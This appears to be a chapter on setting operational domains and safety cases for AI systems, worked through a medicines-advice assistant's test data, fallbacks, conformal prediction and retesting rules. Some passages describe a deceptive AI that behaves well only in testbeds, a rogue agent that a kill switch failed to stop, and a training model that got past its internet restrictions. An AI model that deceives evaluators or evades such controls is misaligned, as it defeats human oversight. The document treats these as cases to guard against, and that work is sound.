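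The number of testbeds limits how confident we can be in a method. A method that succeeds on all 20 testbeds could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, by the same calculation as for 20 clean runs. The 14% limit also assumes that the real problem is like a random draw from the same collection as the testbeds. It probably isn't, because researchers can build testbeds only for problems where they can check the answer.

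A deceptive AI would be the hardest case. In most testbeds the model has no reason to mislead the researchers, or misleads them only because they trained it to. If a more capable model could tell the testbed from the real situation, it could behave well in the first and badly in the second, and even a wide variety of testbeds would not reveal the difference. Testbeds are therefore best suited to studying ordinary failures of generalisation. Relying on them when the model might be deceptive requires a separate reason to believe that it isn't deceiving anyone, which is why Carlsmith makes establishing this the first step.

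The medicines company faces a smaller version of the same problem. Some adults will write to the assistant after taking an overdose, and the company can't ethically wait for these cases to find out how it responds, so it has to use simulated users. It can check the simulation against the pilot on everyday questions, such as those about hay fever tablets. If simulated and real users produce similar failure rates there, the company has some reason to trust the simulation elsewhere. But the people in the pilot were mostly calm. Someone who has taken an overdose may write in fragments, leave out the name of the medicine or stop replying, and the comparison doesn't show whether the simulated users do this realistically. Old records from a poisons helpline would make a closer testbed, because they contain what frightened people really said, and specialists can establish what the right advice would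 have been.

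## Restating the domain and deciding what happens outside it

The medicines company's tests support its claim for conversations of 10 turns but not of 20, and they show that excluding children from the stated domain does not protect them. The company now has to decide what to claim instead, and what the assistant should do when somebody goes outside the new limits.

### Four choices for each condition

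For each condition, a developer can keep the limit where it is, narrow the domain, repair the system and test again, or add a fallback.

Keeping the limit is reasonable when the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below the tolerance. The measured rate alone is not enough, so the claim is still unproven at 20 turns. More conversations probably wouldn't help there, because if the true rate is the 1.0% the company measured, the upper bound will nearly always stay above 1.0%. The company should treat an unproven condition as outside the domain.

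Narrowing the domain is quick and cheap, and it suits conditions that are rare or where people have somewhere better to go. But a new line in the manual protects only the people who read it, so the company usually needs a fallback as well. A fallback is essential where people will use the system regardless of what the manual says, as parents will. The company has to keep paying for it, because somebody has to answer the calls.

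Repair takes longest, but only repair gives users the service they wanted. It makes most sense when the condition is common and the engineers know what causes the failure. They then have to test the repair on new cases and rerun the tests the system had already passed, in case the repair broke something else.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out for AI developers the order in which safety engineers prefer to deal with hazards. Engineers eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under British regulation, risks should also be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company that has met a 1% tolerance should keep reducing the risk until further work would cost grossly more than it is worth.

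### New limits for the medicines assistant

The company makes these decisions:

| Condition | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 turns | 0.8% at 10 turns, upper bound 0.96% | Keep, if pharmacists confirm the scoring |
| 11 to 20 turns | 1.0% at 20 turns, upper bound about 1.2% | Narrow: hand over to a pharmacist after 10 turns |
| More than 20 turns | 1.5% at 40 turns, 3.2% at 80 | Same handover |
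| Questions about children | 12% in 200 conversations | Block and refer to a pharmacist; repair and test again |
| Formulary offline | 6% for the model alone; complete assistant untested | Fallback: give no doses |
| Pregnancy, pasted letters, questions for another adult | No tests | Hand over to a pharmacist until tested |
| English with many mistakes | No tests | Test before launch |

The first decision has very little margin. With 10,000 conversations, the upper bound stays below 1% only if there were at most 83 failures. The scoring program found 80, so if it missed four, the claim is unproven even at ten turns. Halving the number of subtle mistakes that get past the filter would lower the rate to 0.44%. That would provide a proper margin and might let the company raise the limit again.

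The company uses the model-alone rate for an offline formulary because the filter may also depend on the formulary, so both safeguards could fail at the same time. It tests English with many mistakes instead of excluding it, since the assistant can't sensibly turn people away for their spelling.

The assistant has to actually hand the user over after ten turns, because if it just ended the conversation, many people would start another. Two ten-turn conversations carry about a 1.6% chance of at least one unsupported dose (1 − 0.992²), compared with 1.0% for one conversation of 20 turns. The company would meet its per-conversation tolerance while making its users less safe.

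Handovers also need staff. In the pilot, 12% of conversations lasted more than ten turns. If another 2% are about children, 1,000 conversations a day will produce up to 140 handovers. At five minutes each, that is nearly 12 hours of a pharmacist's time a day. The company needs a plan for overnight handovers too, because there may be no pharmacist available.

The block on children's questions can end when the repaired assistant passes a new test, for example 299 new conversations about children in which it gives no unsupported dose. The old 200 conversations can't be used for this test because the engineers will have used them to make the repair.

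### How a system can tell that it is outside its domain

Explicit checks are the most dependable method. Ordinary software can count turns and check whether the formulary is responding, without relying on the model's judgement. Age is harder to check. The assistant can ask who the medicine is for and how old they are before giving a dose, but people may ignore the question or answer it wrongly.

The company could add a classifier that flags conversations about children. Suppose it misses 5% of them. If the assistant gave an unsupported dose in 12% of the missed conversations, the rate for all conversations about children would be 0.6%, within the tolerance. However, the classifier will mostly miss conversations in which the parent never mentions a child, and there the assistant will probably give an adult dose. If 60% of the missed conversations contain an unsupported dose, the overall rate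 is 3%. To bring it below 1%, the classifier would have to catch more than 98% of conversations about children.

Of 1,000 conversations, 20 are about children and the classifier catches 19. If it also flags 3% of the other 980, it will flag 29 conversations about adults, so most flags will be false alarms. The assistant should therefore respond to a flag by asking the patient's age, and refer the person only if the answer is under 18 or unclear.

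A developer can also flag messages that are unlike those in the safety tests. This could catch a pasted hospital letter, but probably not a question about a child's dose that is worded like one about an adult's. Another option is to monitor activity inside the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect this activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour, such as unauthorised access, rather than unusual questions. It adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

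The system can also abstain, declining to answer when its confidence is low. But confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is complete. In multiple-choice medical tests, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that removing key details from a question changed models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. A model may therefore remain fairly confident even when it doesn't know the patient's age. Neither larger models nor models with extra training in following instructions were consistently better at abstaining. The study had more success with conformal prediction, a way of identifying overconfident answers.

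### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out:

1. Collect n calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score how badly the model did on each case. A simple score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
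3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and put the scores in order from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, calculate the score each possible answer would have if it were right, and keep every answer that scores q or less.

The set will include the right answer with probability at least 1 − α if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance that it is among the lowest k is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even for a poor model, which gets a high threshold and produces large sets.

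Free text is harder to score because a correct answer can take many equivalent forms, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains. The medicines company avoids this by having the model choose among the doses in the formulary entry. It collects 999 questions from adults and sets α at 1%, so k is 990. Suppose the 990th score is 0.97. The set then contains every dose to which the model assigns a probability of at least 3%. If the probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%, the set has one dose and the assistant gives it. If they are 70%, 28% and 2%, the set has two, so the assistant asks another question or hands over to a pharmacist.

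With this rule, the assistant gives a wrong dose for at most 1% of all questions, because it can do so only when the set leaves out the right one. But if it answers only half of the questions, up to 2% of its answers could be wrong. The company's tolerance also applies to whole conversations. If each contains three questions about doses, α has to be about 0.33%, which requires at least 299 calibration questions. With fewer, the formula in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the threshold infinite, and every dose goes into the set.

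The guarantee no longer holds outside the assistant's domain. Suppose a parent asks "how much can he have?" without mentioning that the child is six. The model gives the usual adult dose a probability of 98%, the set contains only that dose, and the assistant confidently recommends it. The calibration questions all came from adults, so the threshold doesn't reflect how often the model is wrong about children. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that new data often differ from the calibration data, and that the standard method then tends to include the right answer less often than guaranteed. In the paper's experiments, an adjusted method came closer to the guaranteed rate.

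Adding children's questions to the calibration data would not ensure reliable coverage for children, because, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses, the guarantee holds only on average. If 2% of questions are about children, the sets could leave out the right dose for half of them and still include it for 99% of questions overall. The company could calibrate separately for children, but the assistant would then need to identify which questions are about them. Conformal prediction is therefore better for handling doubtful cases inside the domain than for detecting when the assistant has left it.

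### Stopping safely

When a self-driving car can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it needs to reach a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which SAE's J3016 standard calls a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car has to reach this state without help. If it starts to snow and the car's operational design domain excludes snow, the car might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights.

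A fallback that is usually safe can still cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but the taxi's software had assessed the situation incorrectly.

An agent halfway through a task may have no safe way to stop. Suppose the medicines assistant can use a pharmacy's ordering system, and the formulary goes offline after it has cancelled a patient's old tablets but before it has ordered the new ones. If it stops, the patient has no tablets, but if it continues, it may order the wrong dose. Ordering the new tablets first would risk the patient receiving both. The company can avoid the problem by having the assistant prepare both changes for a pharmacist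 to confirm together, so that it can stop at any earlier point without having changed anything. Other tasks are harder to arrange this way, such as negotiating by email, where the agent can't take back an offer it has already sent.

The stop command also has to work. In an essay for The Atlantic, former OpenAI employee David Robinson described a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. OpenAI has since described a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But stopping a model's output doesn't reverse what it has already done, and programs it has started may keep running.

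Someone also has to decide when to give the command. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a good default because staff can act without first proving that something is wrong. However, Help Net Security reports that OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could continue for an hour.

Pausing by default suits training especially well, since the main drawback is delay. After a model in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An 11-day pause would be harder for a company whose agent runs its payroll.

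### Putting the domain into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. One definition that Feakins and colleagues quote requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so the domain is part of the claim. In their example for AI, the top claim is that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operational context, such as public access through an API.

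The medicines company's top claim could be that the assistant gives an unsupported dose in at most 1% of English conversations of up to ten turns, with adults asking about their own medicines, while the formulary is available. The company also has to argue that the assistant can tell when a conversation is outside those limits, and that it responds safely when one is. Writing out the argument makes it obvious that most of the company's evidence so far is about conversations inside the limits.

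Feakins and colleagues complain that some safety cases for AI attach evidence to a claim without an argument connecting the two. If the evidence is 80 failures in 10,000 simulated conversations, for example, the company also has to explain why those conversations are enough like real ones and why it trusts the program that counted the failures.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. Several senior people should review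 each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The guidelines' own domain is limited to reinforcement learning and excludes the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An argument that a model is safe to train in a sealed environment doesn't automatically apply to a product with internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before internal use and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

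Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that safety cases for frontier AI usually begin too late. They include *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, in this criticism, though they acknowledge that it briefly discusses the rest of a system's life. In their view, too many of these cases amount to a report that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A developer who writes the argument at the end may produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only serves to approve a decision already made.

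OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet this objection because they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a system's life into separate safety cases, and the guidelines cover only one stage. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues has placeholders instead of measured results, so it shows how to lay out a fuller argument but provides no evidence that such an argument would make a model safer.

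Another objection concerns risks that nobody has listed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi called OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list but worried about "the enumeration pattern", and doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a serious problem for a system that can find ways to fail that its developers didn't think of. It is less serious for the medicines assistant, but it still applies, because the company forgot to consider pregnancy.

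### When to test again

A safety case applies to the system that the company tested. Some changes mean that the company has to repeat at least part of the work:

| Change | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any behaviour, even if the ordinary scores are the same | Repeat all the tests, including those outside the domain |
| System prompt or filter | The mistakes that get through | Try the saved failures, then test the complete assistant on new conversations |
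| Tools | What the assistant can do, and so what counts as a failure | Check that the safety property still makes sense, then test the complete assistant |
| Users | How common each condition is, and which conditions occur at all | Audit recent conversations and test any new groups |

A fault in one model may also call for new tests of others. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking where developers have used a model's output, such as for training data or grading, so they can deal with the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. If the medicines company discovered a fault in its scoring program, it would have to rescore every test that relied on the program.

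Some changes come from outside the company, as when a supplier updates the model or a dose in the formulary is revised. Mirto and colleagues recommend monitoring systems after release and refreshing the evidence. The company could run 1,000 test conversations every week and would expect about eight failures. It would immediately notice if the failure rate rose to 3%, which would produce about 30 failures. A rise to 1.2% would produce about 12, which could easily be chance, so the company should also look at the total over several months.

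Repeating every test after every small change would discourage companies from making improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this for medical devices with a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it requires, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. Mirto and colleagues report that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives is still a draft.

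If the FDA regulated the medicines assistant as a device, a plan might cover improvements to the filter and require the upper bound on the failure rate to stay below 1% at ten turns. Adding children's medicines would probably need a new application, because these plans generally have to keep a device within its existing intended use.
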